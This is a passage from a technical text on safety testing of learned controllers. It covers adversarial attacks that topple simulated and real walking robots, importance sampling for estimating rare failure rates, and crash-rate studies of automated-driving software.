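The tighter bound additionally assumes that the robustness value varies continuously within each region and that the Gaussian process describes it well between the simulated points. As with random sampling, the result covers only one input format and gives a share of the input space, not a failure rate in service.

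The competition's figures allow a rough check of these assumptions. As with the magnet, random sampling's mean gives the share of inputs that fail, to within about a factor of two over ten runs. The table compares this estimate with the bounds from Part-X in the step format, where both methods should be searching the same inputs.

| Requirement | Mean random simulations before a failure | Share that fails, from random sampling | Part-X bounds |
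|---|---|---|---|
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 18.8 | 5.3% | 12–28% |
| Stay in first gear for 2.5 s | 20.5 | 4.9% | 22–59% |
| Stay in second gear for 2.5 s | 74.1 | 1.3% | 0–0% |
| Stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s | 47.9 | 2.1% | 0–7.7% |
| Magnet settles, tolerance 0.03 | 277.2 | 0.4% | 0–13.6% |

Only the last two intervals contain the share from random sampling. The result for second gear is the most worrying, because Part-X itself found failures in all ten runs and still gave an upper bound of zero. It did the same for a requirement on the gaps between the five cars. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds but decline to analyse them in depth. Plateaus in the gear requirements may be one cause of the errors, since a Gaussian process normally assumes a smooth function, but the plateaus cannot explain the error for engine speed.

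Part-X was still a good search program. In every run, it found an input that broke the speed limit of 120, after about 31 simulations with step inputs. Its bounds are harder to rely on. For the condenser in the free format, both bounds were zero, although FReaK had found failures there. A tester who wants to quote such a bound should first use part of the simulation budget for random sampling and check that the results agree with the bound.

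## Walking robots: adversarial tests of learned controllers

Most of the search programs in the benchmark competition fix the whole input signal before each run. A learned adversary instead observes the machine during the run and chooses each input in response. Researchers have trained such adversaries to topple walking robots, including one whose controller had performed well in a demanding underground competition.

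### How a robot learns to walk

Engineers usually train a walking controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The controller is a neural network that takes in the robot's orientation, speed and joint angles many times a second and sets a target angle for each joint. Training rewards it for moving at the commanded speed and penalises faults such as excessive motor torque. Because a simulator never matches the real robot exactly, engineers also vary the simulated conditions, sensor errors and pushes at random. This technique, called domain randomisation, trains the network on a range of conditions that should include the real ones.

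Random variation produces many single disturbances but very few coordinated series. Suppose the simulator draws a new sideways push five times a second, uniformly between 100 newtons to the left and 100 to the right, and the robot falls only if ten pushes in a row average at least 80 per cent of full strength in the directions of a particular left-right pattern. The chance that any ten pushes do this is 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million. It is smaller still if the pushes must also coincide with a wrong orientation reading. Training may occasionally include such a series, but probably too rarely for the network to learn from it.

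### An adversary for a four-legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. The simpler controller walks without measurements of the ground and was trained without random pushes. The other receives 208 height measurements of the ground and keeps a memory of earlier readings. The winning team used it in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

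The adversary was a second neural network that received the same measurements as the controller and could change its attack each time the controller acted. Against the simple controller, it could only push the robot's body, with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. It had three channels of attack against the competition controller.

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
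| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s, about 29° per second |
| Error in the estimated orientation | ±3° about each axis |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Shi and colleagues based the 3° limit on a comparison between the robot's own estimate of its orientation and motion-capture data, recorded while it walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°. They did not attack the joint sensors, because modern ones have negligible errors.

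At each step, an adversary that is meant to make the robot fall receives the reward

r = −1 + 0.1g + 0.05(ωₓ² + ωᵧ²) + 5E

Here g is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ωₓ and ωᵧ are the body's roll and pitch rates in radians per second, and E is the sum of the fractions by which the joint torques exceed their limits. The adversary receives −1.1 per step when the robot stands level and still, and −1 − 0.05 + 0.2 = −0.85 when the robot leans 60° and rolls at 2 radians per second with no torque over its limit. The run ends when the robot falls, so the adversary receives fewer penalties if the fall comes early. The other terms help rank unsuccessful attacks by how close they came to causing a fall, as the miss distance did in the aircraft searches.

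When the researchers removed the −1 from the adversary's reward, the adversary no longer made the robot fall. When they removed either the tilt and rolling terms or the torque term, it still succeeded, but training took about three times as long. Giving the adversary the controller's own reward with the sign reversed also failed. That reward mostly measures how well the robot follows commands, so the adversary gains more when the robot keeps walking badly than when it falls and ends the run.

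An unrestricted adversary learned to flip its attack inputs between their extremes, which real orientation errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the adversary's network weights to favour attacks that change gradually as the robot moves. Each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input by at most a certain factor, and the penalty acts on the product of these factors, which limits the whole network. If three layers have factors of 2, 3 and 1.5, a change of 0.1 in the robot's measurements can change the attack by at most 0.9. For the competition controller, the researchers also limited the change in each attacked value to a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so it needed at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum.

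### Four push tests that found nothing

The researchers compared the adversary with four standard push tests while the simple controller walked the simulated robot forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. All the tests used the same range of forces as the adversary:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push at full strength in a random direction every two seconds
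- a single random shove lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused one in every trial. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent for pushes drawn in the same way, but they don't bound the rate for pushes that respond to the robot's movements.

The adversary also had an advantage in speed, because it could change its push at every step, while the standard tests changed theirs at most once every two seconds. Another experiment suggests that speed was not decisive. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 newtons and override its sideways and turning commands. For comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that had no joint readings and could change its attack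 only five times a second. It toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds on average, enough time for about seven choices.

Only three of the volunteers succeeded, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because each person had five minutes and the adversary had already completed its training. Still, it fairly represents what an engineer could find in a short session of manual testing.

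### Attacks on several channels at once

Adversaries limited to one channel (commands, orientation errors or forces) failed to make the competition controller fall. Adversaries that could use any two channels, or all three, succeeded. Testing each channel separately would therefore have missed these failures. The single-spike tests in the Flight 72 example miss their failure for a similar reason, although that failure involves a combination of two events on the same channel.

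The adversary also learned to use the terrain. In simulation, it turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked immediately without turning the robot. The turn would look harmless in a test that stopped before the robot reached the stairs.

The method does not require a neural network controller. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, it also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, that was run by a conventional predictive controller.

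### Repeating the attack on the real robot

Shi and colleagues then attacked the real ANYmal, using only false commands and orientation errors, which they could feed in through software. They left out the forces because they could not reproduce them accurately. For safety, they kept the robot on flat ground and stopped the attack early enough to prevent damage.

With orientation errors of up to 3°, the real robot lost its balance in much the same way as in the simulator. When the researchers scaled the errors down to 2°, both the real and simulated robots stayed up. This agreement is better evidence for the simulator's accuracy than a fall alone, because a simulator that made the robot too unstable would probably have predicted a fall at 2° as well. It shows that the simulator closely matched the real robot for this attack, but the researchers give no failure rate for the real robot. They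 tested the attacks with forces and stairs only in simulation.

### Attack, retraining and new attack

An engineer can add the attacks to the controller's training. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition controller, with a 5 per cent chance that a simulated robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many attacks can make a robot overcautious.

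A new adversary trained against the improved controller failed to make the robot fall. Scaling the orientation errors up to 5° did not make it fall either, in simulation or on the real robot, even when an operator also pushed it. The improved controller also coped better with a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. On four types of terrain, its error in following the commanded speed changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second.

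A simpler experiment showed that a controller successfully retrained against some attacks can still fail against others. The researchers let an adversary push the simple controller's robot forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other. The adversary made the robot fall, and the researchers retrained the controller on those attacks. A new adversary that could also push towards the other side made the robot fall again, mainly with pushes in that direction.

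In that case, the researchers had deliberately restricted the first adversary. In another experiment, they restricted the controller's training to pushes within 45° of the forward-and-back line, which left the robot weak against pushes from either side. The first adversary found the weakness on only one side. After the researchers retrained the controller, the second adversary found the weakness on the other side, and a second round of retraining improved the controller's resistance to pushes from both.

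Repairing a weakness on one side of the robot did not repair the matching weakness on the other, although the two sides are almost mirror images, because the network had learned responses to particular situations rather than a general rule about balance. Training can address this pair of weaknesses directly by penalising the network whenever mirrored situations do not produce mirrored movements. Most weaknesses have no such obvious partner, and each search tends to settle on one type of attack, so the new adversary's failure against the improved competition controller is encouraging but limited evidence of robustness. Repeating the search with different starting values or rewards gives better coverage. Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the reward and obtained adversaries that made the robot's body hit its own leg or overloaded a knee motor.

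They also compared controllers by training a new adversary against each one, then reducing the permitted force until the robot could withstand it. An adversary limited to 100 newtons could still topple a robot whose controller had trained with random pushes of up to that force, although this took more force than toppling one whose controller lacked that training. Retraining the controller against an adversary raised the required force again. This method gives an upper bound on the weakest push that can topple the robot, because a better adversary might need less force.

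### Do newer controllers withstand attack?

Humanoids, which balance on two legs, offer a harder test. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary can disturb the sensor readings, the height map of the ground, the controller's outputs and the motors. At each step it also chooses whether to attack, and it incurs a penalty λ for each step on which it does. It learned not to attack on flat ground and to attack briefly as the robot began to climb stairs.

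The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the robot completed its task. The random disturbances and the attacks had the same limits.

| Test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attacks | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Domain randomisation made the controller good at surviving random disturbances but did not protect it from the attacks. Adversarial training protected it against both. But Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new adversary against the finished controller. If they reused the one from training, the 95.7 per cent shows only that the controller had learned to resist that adversary. ANYmal's simple controller would also have done well in such a test after its first round of retraining.

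The penalty λ also affected how useful the attacks were for training. The adversary attacked almost constantly when λ was very low and hardly at all when it was very high. Controllers trained with a value in between performed best. Constant attacks can teach a robot to move cautiously all the time, which reduces its performance when undisturbed.

Other recent studies rely mainly on milder tests:

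- In *GPO* (2026), researchers disturbed a four-legged robot with a falling 5-kilogram dumbbell and thrown basketballs.
- In *Workhorse* (2026), a person kicked a G1 and pushed it with a stick while it carried boxes.
- In *ADAPT* (2026), researchers varied the size, place and direction of the disturbances and went beyond the sizes used in training. A humanoid controller that received an estimate of the outside forces did better than one that did not.
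- In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), the push test changes the robot's speed at random every five seconds.

These tests show that the robots can recover from a hard knock, but not that they would withstand a learned adversary, because ANYmal's simple controller also survived every standard push test. Even adversarial training may improve results in such tests only modestly. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), two-legged robots under constant forces stayed up for an average of 9.71 seconds with adversarial training and 8.48 seconds without it.

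Some researchers search for difficult terrains instead of difficult pushes. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a program that looks for terrains causing different types of failure in simulated two- and four-legged robots. This variety makes the program less likely to find the same weakness repeatedly. Training on these terrains also improved the controllers.

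### Falls that need only an awkward start

A robot can also fall when nothing disturbs it after the start. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) varied only the starting position and speed of a simulated humanoid. They changed each of 47 values by at most 0.01 from the normal standing pose. The trained controller failed from 112 of 100,000 random starts.

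Prior Random Testing requires no training. The tester names the conditions they expect to be hardest, in this case those furthest from the standing pose. The program tries these early and places each further test far from the earlier ones. The method needed 525 tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 1,261 for random testing. Its lead over two of the more elaborate search programs could be due to chance, because each program had only 20 attempts.

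The method depends on a good guess about where the failures are. In a simpler task, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the failures were not quite where the researchers had expected. Their method then needed 444 tests, while a program guided by the controller's reward needed 96. Lin and colleagues' approach is a useful first check because it takes little computation, but it cannot find a coordinated series of pushes because it changes nothing after the run begins.

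### What retraining can cost

Retraining on failures can make a controller worse at its main task. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated ship to reach a goal while giving way to another ship when the traffic rules require it. Before each round of training, a search program looked for movements of the other ship that would make the current controller break a rule. They then trained the controller on the scenarios the search produced.

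The rules have the form "if the ships meet in this way, then give way". As with the engine speed requirement in the benchmark tests, a single robustness value for such a rule may not show the search's progress. Müller and colleagues therefore score the two parts of the rule separately. The search first brings the ships into an encounter, then tries to make the controller respond wrongly. Without separate scores, a ship that avoided every encounter would appear to obey the rules perfectly.

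| Measure | Ordinary training | Training on searched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, random traffic | 75% | 44–47% |
| Obeyed a rule that applied, random traffic | 78% | 89–90% |
| Obeyed a rule that applied, difficult traffic | 36% | 72–73% |

The ranges cover three search methods, which gave similar results. The ships followed the traffic rules more often but reached their goals much less often. ANYmal's controller had no comparable loss of performance, perhaps because it was exposed to the adversary only 5 per cent of the time, whereas the ships in the right-hand column were trained entirely on scenarios from the search. Mixing ordinary traffic with those scenarios might preserve more of the ships' original performance, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

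The difficult traffic came from scenarios that the search had produced during training, not from a new search against the finished controllers. Even so, ships with retrained controllers broke the rules in more than a quarter of the encounters where the rules applied. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a separate safeguard that takes over when the learned controller's proposed action would break a rule.

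### Could nature produce these sequences?

One objection to all these results is that an adversary reads the robot's state and picks the worst moment to disturb it, whereas gusts, slippery floors and sensor errors are not timed to make it fall. If the resulting sequence would never occur in service, a designer who guards against it may waste effort or make the robot needlessly cautious.

Shi and colleagues address this partly by limiting the size of each input. Their 3° limit is realistic, since errors almost that large occurred on an indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. But a sequence can be improbable even if each of its values is ordinary. Suppose an attack lasts one second and contains 50 successive orientation errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being close enough to the required value. The probability of the whole sequence is then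 10⁻⁵⁰. Real errors drift, however, so neighbouring values are similar. If the error effectively changes only five times a second, the same calculation gives 10⁻⁵, and a robot that walked continuously would encounter the sequence about once a day. The size limit is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the attack is a practical danger.

Requiring smooth inputs helps because it excludes rapid flips that no real estimator would produce. The requirement suits forces less well, because kicks and collisions are abrupt and an adversary whose forces need 0.2 seconds to build up cannot imitate them. It can therefore exclude some real dangers along with the artificial ones. A smooth input may also still be unlikely, such as a slow drift in the worst direction at the worst time.

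A penalty for improbable inputs, as in the aircraft searches, answers the objection most directly. Zhang and colleagues' λ is a crude version. If a disturbance occurs on each step with independent probability q, every additional disturbed step lowers the logarithm of the sequence's probability by

ln((1 − q) / q)

which is 4.6 when q is 1 per cent. A fixed charge per attacked step therefore has the same form as a probability penalty under this simple model. But Zhang and colleagues chose λ for its effect on training, not from measured frequencies, and the charge is the same for a slight disturbance as for a severe one. A more faithful penalty needs a disturbance model, and the search then inherits that model's mistakes.

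Two further restrictions concern fairness more than probability. Müller and colleagues require the other ship to obey its own traffic rules, so that their controller can't fail merely because the other ship broke them. Failure on a sequence that no controller could survive shows a limit of the machine rather than a fault in its software, and Lin and colleagues checked that even their most difficult starting conditions were solvable.

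The objection also assumes that natural disturbances are independent of what the robot is doing. When a foot slips, the slip disturbs the robot's balance and can also make its orientation estimate worse. An operator who sees the robot stumble may change the command at the same moment. All three of Shi and colleagues' channels would then be disturbed together, without an adversary, just when the robot is least stable. A simulator that draws each disturbance independently makes such combinations look much rarer than they are.

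The test on the real ANYmal shows that the robot would fall if it met the sequence, but it does not answer the objection that this may never happen, because the researchers inserted the false readings themselves. Zhang and colleagues' trials with the real G1 are more relevant because they involved no artificial attack. On a purpose-built test course, each controller made 20 attempts on each of five terrains: slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The controller trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of its 100 attempts, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. On stairs, the success rate rose from 45 to 85 per cent. Some of the gain may come from additional training, since the adversarial stage starts from a controller that can already walk. Still, the result suggests that the attacks exposed weaknesses that matter on ordinary ground, whether or not the exact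 sequences would ever occur there.

Engineers could test the objection more directly by recording a robot's orientation errors, commands and slips over many hours on rough ground. They could fit a disturbance model that captures how the recorded channels vary together, and use it to penalise improbable attacks. They could then compare the most dangerous remaining attacks with the robot's actual stumbles.

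## Automated driving: estimating how often rare failures occur

An adversary that topples a robot in every trial shows that the robot can fall, but not how often it will fall in service. Researchers who test automated cars have also tried to measure how often failures occur. They still bias the simulator towards dangerous situations, but they record how much they have biased it and correct the result for that bias.

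### Why a release decision needs a rate

Any car can crash, so a list of simulated crashes cannot show whether a car is safe enough to sell. Suppose a search finds one kind of collision in controller A and 20 kinds in controller B. If A's collision happens once in 10,000 miles and B's 20 kinds together happen once in 100 million miles, B is far safer. Uesato and colleagues describe a company that decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. That company should release its car only if its rate of at-fault accidents is below 10⁻⁸ per mile.

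Developers also need failure rates to choose between versions of a system. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid controller, saved at different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

Measuring a small rate by random testing takes a great many runs. If a controller fails in a fraction P of runs, n runs produce nP failures on average, with a standard error of about √(nP). The relative error is therefore

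1 / √(nP)

Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 observed failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs, or about 32 years of computing at ten seconds a run. A smaller test can only put an upper limit on the rate. If n runs produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 3 million runs without a failure would put the limit at one in a million.

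### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x in service. The failure rate P is the integral of f(x) over all failing values of x. Now let the tester draw x from a different density g(x), chosen to produce more failures. Multiplying and dividing by g leaves the integral unchanged:

P = ∫ f(x) dx = ∫ [f(x) / g(x)] × g(x) dx, over the failing values of x

The right-hand side is the average of the weight f(x)/g(x) over runs drawn from g, with safe runs counted as zero. If the tester makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than in service, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average is correct for any g that can produce every failing value, but a good g needs far fewer runs.

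As an example, let x follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the controller fail when x exceeds 4.75. The true rate is 1.02 in a million. The tester draws x from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead, so half the runs fail. The weight of a run is then

w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

| Value drawn | Result | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
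| 4.00 | Safe | 0 |
| 4.76 | Failure | 0.000012 |
| 5.25 | Failure | 0.0000012 |
| 5.75 | Failure | 0.0000001 |

The number of runs needed depends on how much these contributions vary. Their mean square is 6.38 times P², so the relative error after n runs is √(5.38/n). It falls to 10 per cent at about 540 runs, about 185,000 times fewer than random testing needs. A distribution centred on 7 needs about 6,400 runs, so the choice of centre is not critical.

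### The failures that the sampler never draws

Suppose the same controller also fails when x is below −4.75, for example because a gust from the left is as dangerous as one from the right. The true rate is then 2.03 in a million. The sampler centred on 4.75 produces a value below −4.75 about once in 10²¹ draws, so in practice its estimate is still 1.02 in a million, with an error bar of 10 per cent. Running it ten times longer shrinks the error bar but does not correct the estimate.

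In theory the method remains correct, because one of those rare draws would have a large enough weight to make up the difference. But an error bar calculated from the completed runs cannot account for a draw that did not occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) replaces the usual error bar with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. It uses concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average can stray, but guarantees of this kind depend on limits to how large a weight can be.

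The tester can check whether the sampler has missed part of the range of x by averaging the weights of all runs, including safe ones. Over enough runs, this average must be 1. With 540 draws around 4.75, it is typically only a few hundredths, because the sampler has missed nearly all ordinary values of x. The low average shows that the missed region is large, but not whether it contains any failures.

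If the tester knows that failures occur on both sides, drawing half the runs around 4.75 and half around −4.75 measures the combined rate to within 10 per cent in the same 540 runs. If the tester does not know, a common precaution is to draw some runs from the natural distribution. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) does this so that the sampler eventually reaches every region, but that can take a long time. If a tenth of 540 runs come from the natural distribution, the chance that any of the 54 falls below −4.75 is about one in 18,000.

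### From one disturbance to a whole drive

A drive contains thousands of disturbances, and its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in sharply at one moment in 10,000 and the tester raises this to one in ten. A cut-in then multiplies the weight by 0.001, and each moment without one multiplies it by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. After 50 moments without a cut-in the weight has grown to 193, so changing the probabilities at every step makes the estimate unreliable, because a single crash with some other cause could dominate it.

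*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes how other vehicles drive only at dangerous moments, and only one vehicle at a time. For each nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it causes a crash, then adds up the products. It selects the vehicle with the highest total and raises its probability of making a dangerous manoeuvre, while the others drive naturally. At other moments the ratio is 1 and the weight stays the same.

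### How a program learns where to sample

In the normal example, the tester knew where the failures were. For a real controller, a program has to find out.

The cross-entropy method moves the sampling distribution towards failure in rounds. In each round, the program draws a batch of runs, keeps the tenth that came closest to failure, and fits the next distribution to them, using weights to undo the earlier shifts. For the one-sided example, large batches would give these values:

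| Round | Centre of the draws | Cut-off for the closest tenth | Next centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 (failure) | 4.94 |

The program reaches the failures in four rounds, although random testing would rarely produce one. When failures lie at both extremes, a single normal distribution can't fit them, because the runs closest to failure average out near zero.

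Another approach splits the rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million chance is the product of six one-in-ten chances, and in the example the stages end at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The program estimates the chance of passing from each stage to the next and multiplies the six results. In traffic, it would keep the drives with the nearest misses, copy them part of the way through and continue each copy with new random traffic. An error of 10 per cent takes about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, if the runs within a stage are independent. The real number is higher because copies of the same drive are not independent. This method is much slower than a well-placed sampler, but it starts from natural draws, so it can find both kinds of failure if the program ranks runs by distance from zero in either direction.

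Both methods need a score that ranks safe runs by how close they came to failing. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the controller failed, and their humanoid very rarely did. They therefore trained a network on earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which fail more often, to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. The program then draws each condition in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of the predicted chance. A condition with a predicted 25 per cent chance of failure therefore gets five times the boost of one with a 1 per cent chance. The square root is the best choice when the starting condition doesn't fully determine the outcome.

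The tests used the humanoid and a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. Random testing of the car needed a median of about 1,000 episodes to find one crash, while the guided search needed five. The gain was smaller for estimating the failure rate, because that requires sampling every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

| Episodes needed to be within a factor of 3 of the true rate, 95% of the time | Random testing | Importance sampling |
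|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues knew the true failure rates because they had also run 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. Such extensive random testing is the best available check for missed failures, but it is impractical at the low failure rates that a road car must achieve. Their method also assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. A simpler method, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid because the controller had learned to handle exactly those conditions.

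Reinforcement learning can train the surrounding traffic to be dangerous, but most moments on the road are uneventful and don't help with the training. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with virtual traffic around it, and reported that their method measured its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

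### A crash rate for Autoware

Feng also co-authored the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. Its second part, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The test had two halves, one to find examples of failures and one to measure their rate.

In the first half, the car faced 14 fixed situations, such as a left turn across traffic, at several levels of difficulty. It passed a situation only if it never collided. Autoware passed six. It never collided when another car cut in, but it collided in 79 per cent of the runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. These percentages are not failure rates in service, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases and did not reweight the results.

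In the second half, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, in traffic that became more dangerous at critical moments. After reweighting, its crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles. The researchers compare this with a human rate of 3.00 per million miles, taken from Michigan crash data, which is about 1,000 times lower. Simulators count light contacts that drivers often don't report. This probably inflates the difference but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

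The laps also exposed faults that the fixed situations had missed. In one small roundabout, a car that edged in slightly could make Autoware plan a new path and then stop permanently, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because Autoware's prediction software ignores traffic lights.

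The crash rate calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles, so the rate excludes crashes that errors in cameras or other sensors would cause. Their program also estimates how dangerous a manoeuvre is by replacing the tested car with a model of a human driver. If an automated car fails where a human would cope easily, the program rates the situation as safe and does not sample it more often. It could easily have missed Autoware's permanent stop for this reason if the stop had been rarer.

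Autoware's crash rate was also high enough to measure easily. Ordinary simulated driving would produce a crash about every 330 miles, and 33,000 miles would give an estimate within 10 per cent. A car that matched the human rate would need 33 million miles for the same precision, and importance sampling would matter most for such a car. The Autoware result is good evidence that the procedure works from start to finish, but weak evidence about its accuracy on a car that is nearly safe enough to sell.

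The researchers also tested a real Tesla running Full Self-Driving in the fixed situations, and it passed all ten cases. If those cases were random draws, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

### Diffusion models on a commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a much more reliable system, the planning software of an automated truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulator, a car merged in front of the truck while random errors shifted the car's perceived position. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance. A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40 per cent of random runs. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs, which puts its failure rate below 0.15 per cent for these errors.

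The researchers then trained two programs to choose the errors. One used adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning. The other was a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The researchers started with random error sequences, and after each round they kept the 30 per cent that had brought the vehicles closest together and retrained the diffusion model on them, much as in the cross-entropy method. Unlike a single normal distribution, a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures.

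| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of a run's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Reinforcement learning looks far better at finding collisions, but its collisions tended to follow one pattern and required much less likely errors than the diffusion model's. The difference in log-likelihood was about 1,380 in natural logarithms, or some 600 orders of magnitude in likelihood. Runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but no plausible difference in length would make the two sets of collisions equally relevant to real driving. The diffusion model's collisions were more varied and about as probable as ordinary random runs. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough in four of these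 nine collisions, and that the planner was at fault in the other five.

The researchers used the trained programs to find and classify collisions, so neither 94.6 nor 3.1 per cent is a failure rate. To calculate one, they would have to weight each collision by how often the trained program generates that sequence. Warner and colleagues treat their error model as the worst that the truck's specification allows. A sensor meeting the specification should then do no worse, so no one has to measure a particular sensor. But a real sensor whose small errors all point the same way for several seconds could be more dangerous than one with larger, independent errors.

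*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) connects diffusion models to importance sampling mathematically. The method tilts the natural density by multiplying it by exp(βS), where S is a score that should be higher for more dangerous runs and β sets the strength of the tilt. For the normal example with S = x and β = 4.75, this gives exactly the distribution centred on 4.75. Among all distributions with that average score, it departs least from the natural distribution. The proof that tilting makes failures more common depends on the score ranking failures above safe runs. With S = x, failures at the other extreme have the lowest scores, so tilting makes them rarer.

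Other researchers use diffusion models to generate whole traffic scenes. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on recorded driving to learn normal traffic. The program then picks a few vehicles whose paths nearly conflict with the tested car's and pushes only those towards a collision, penalising departures from normal traffic. It found 9 per cent more collisions than the best earlier methods on one collection of recorded drives, nuScenes, and up to 21 per cent more on another, nuPlan. Retraining the tested controller on these scenes made it more robust. The penalty keeps the scenes plausible, but like the other searches, this one counts the failures it provokes and does not estimate how often they would happen.

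### Cheap and detailed simulators

A detailed simulator calculates what the sensors would record and how the tyres and suspension would respond. A simpler one supplies the true positions of other road users and treats the car as a simple moving shape. It runs faster, so testers would prefer to use it for most of the work.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in a detailed simulator and a less detailed one, with two driving systems. The simulators agreed on whether the car failed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one system and 62.3 per cent for the other. Only 11 per cent of the detailed simulator's failures for one system, and 25 per cent for the other, also occurred in the less detailed simulator. (The study's breakdown appears to swap the two systems, since each system's figures imply the other's agreement rate.) Agreement is a poor measure because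 most scenarios are safe. By the same figures, a program that labelled every scenario safe would have agreed with the detailed simulator about 85 and 93 per cent of the time.

Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the simulators would agree. Their search program runs a scenario in the fast simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise. They compared this program with three alternatives, giving each the same computing time and checking reported failures in the detailed simulator.

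| Average confirmed failures per search | Pedestrian crossing | Car cutting in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Fast approximation that predicts danger | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| Choice of simulator by classifier | 247 | 177 | 44 |

The combined method performed best in all three cases and needed 31 per cent fewer runs of the detailed simulator than using that simulator alone. Part of the gain comes from having two simulators, because choosing between them at random found only about a fifth fewer failures than the combined method. The method has a serious flaw for measuring a failure rate, because the less detailed simulator misses some failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in that simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent of the pedestrian scenarios and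 16 per cent of the highway scenarios failed.

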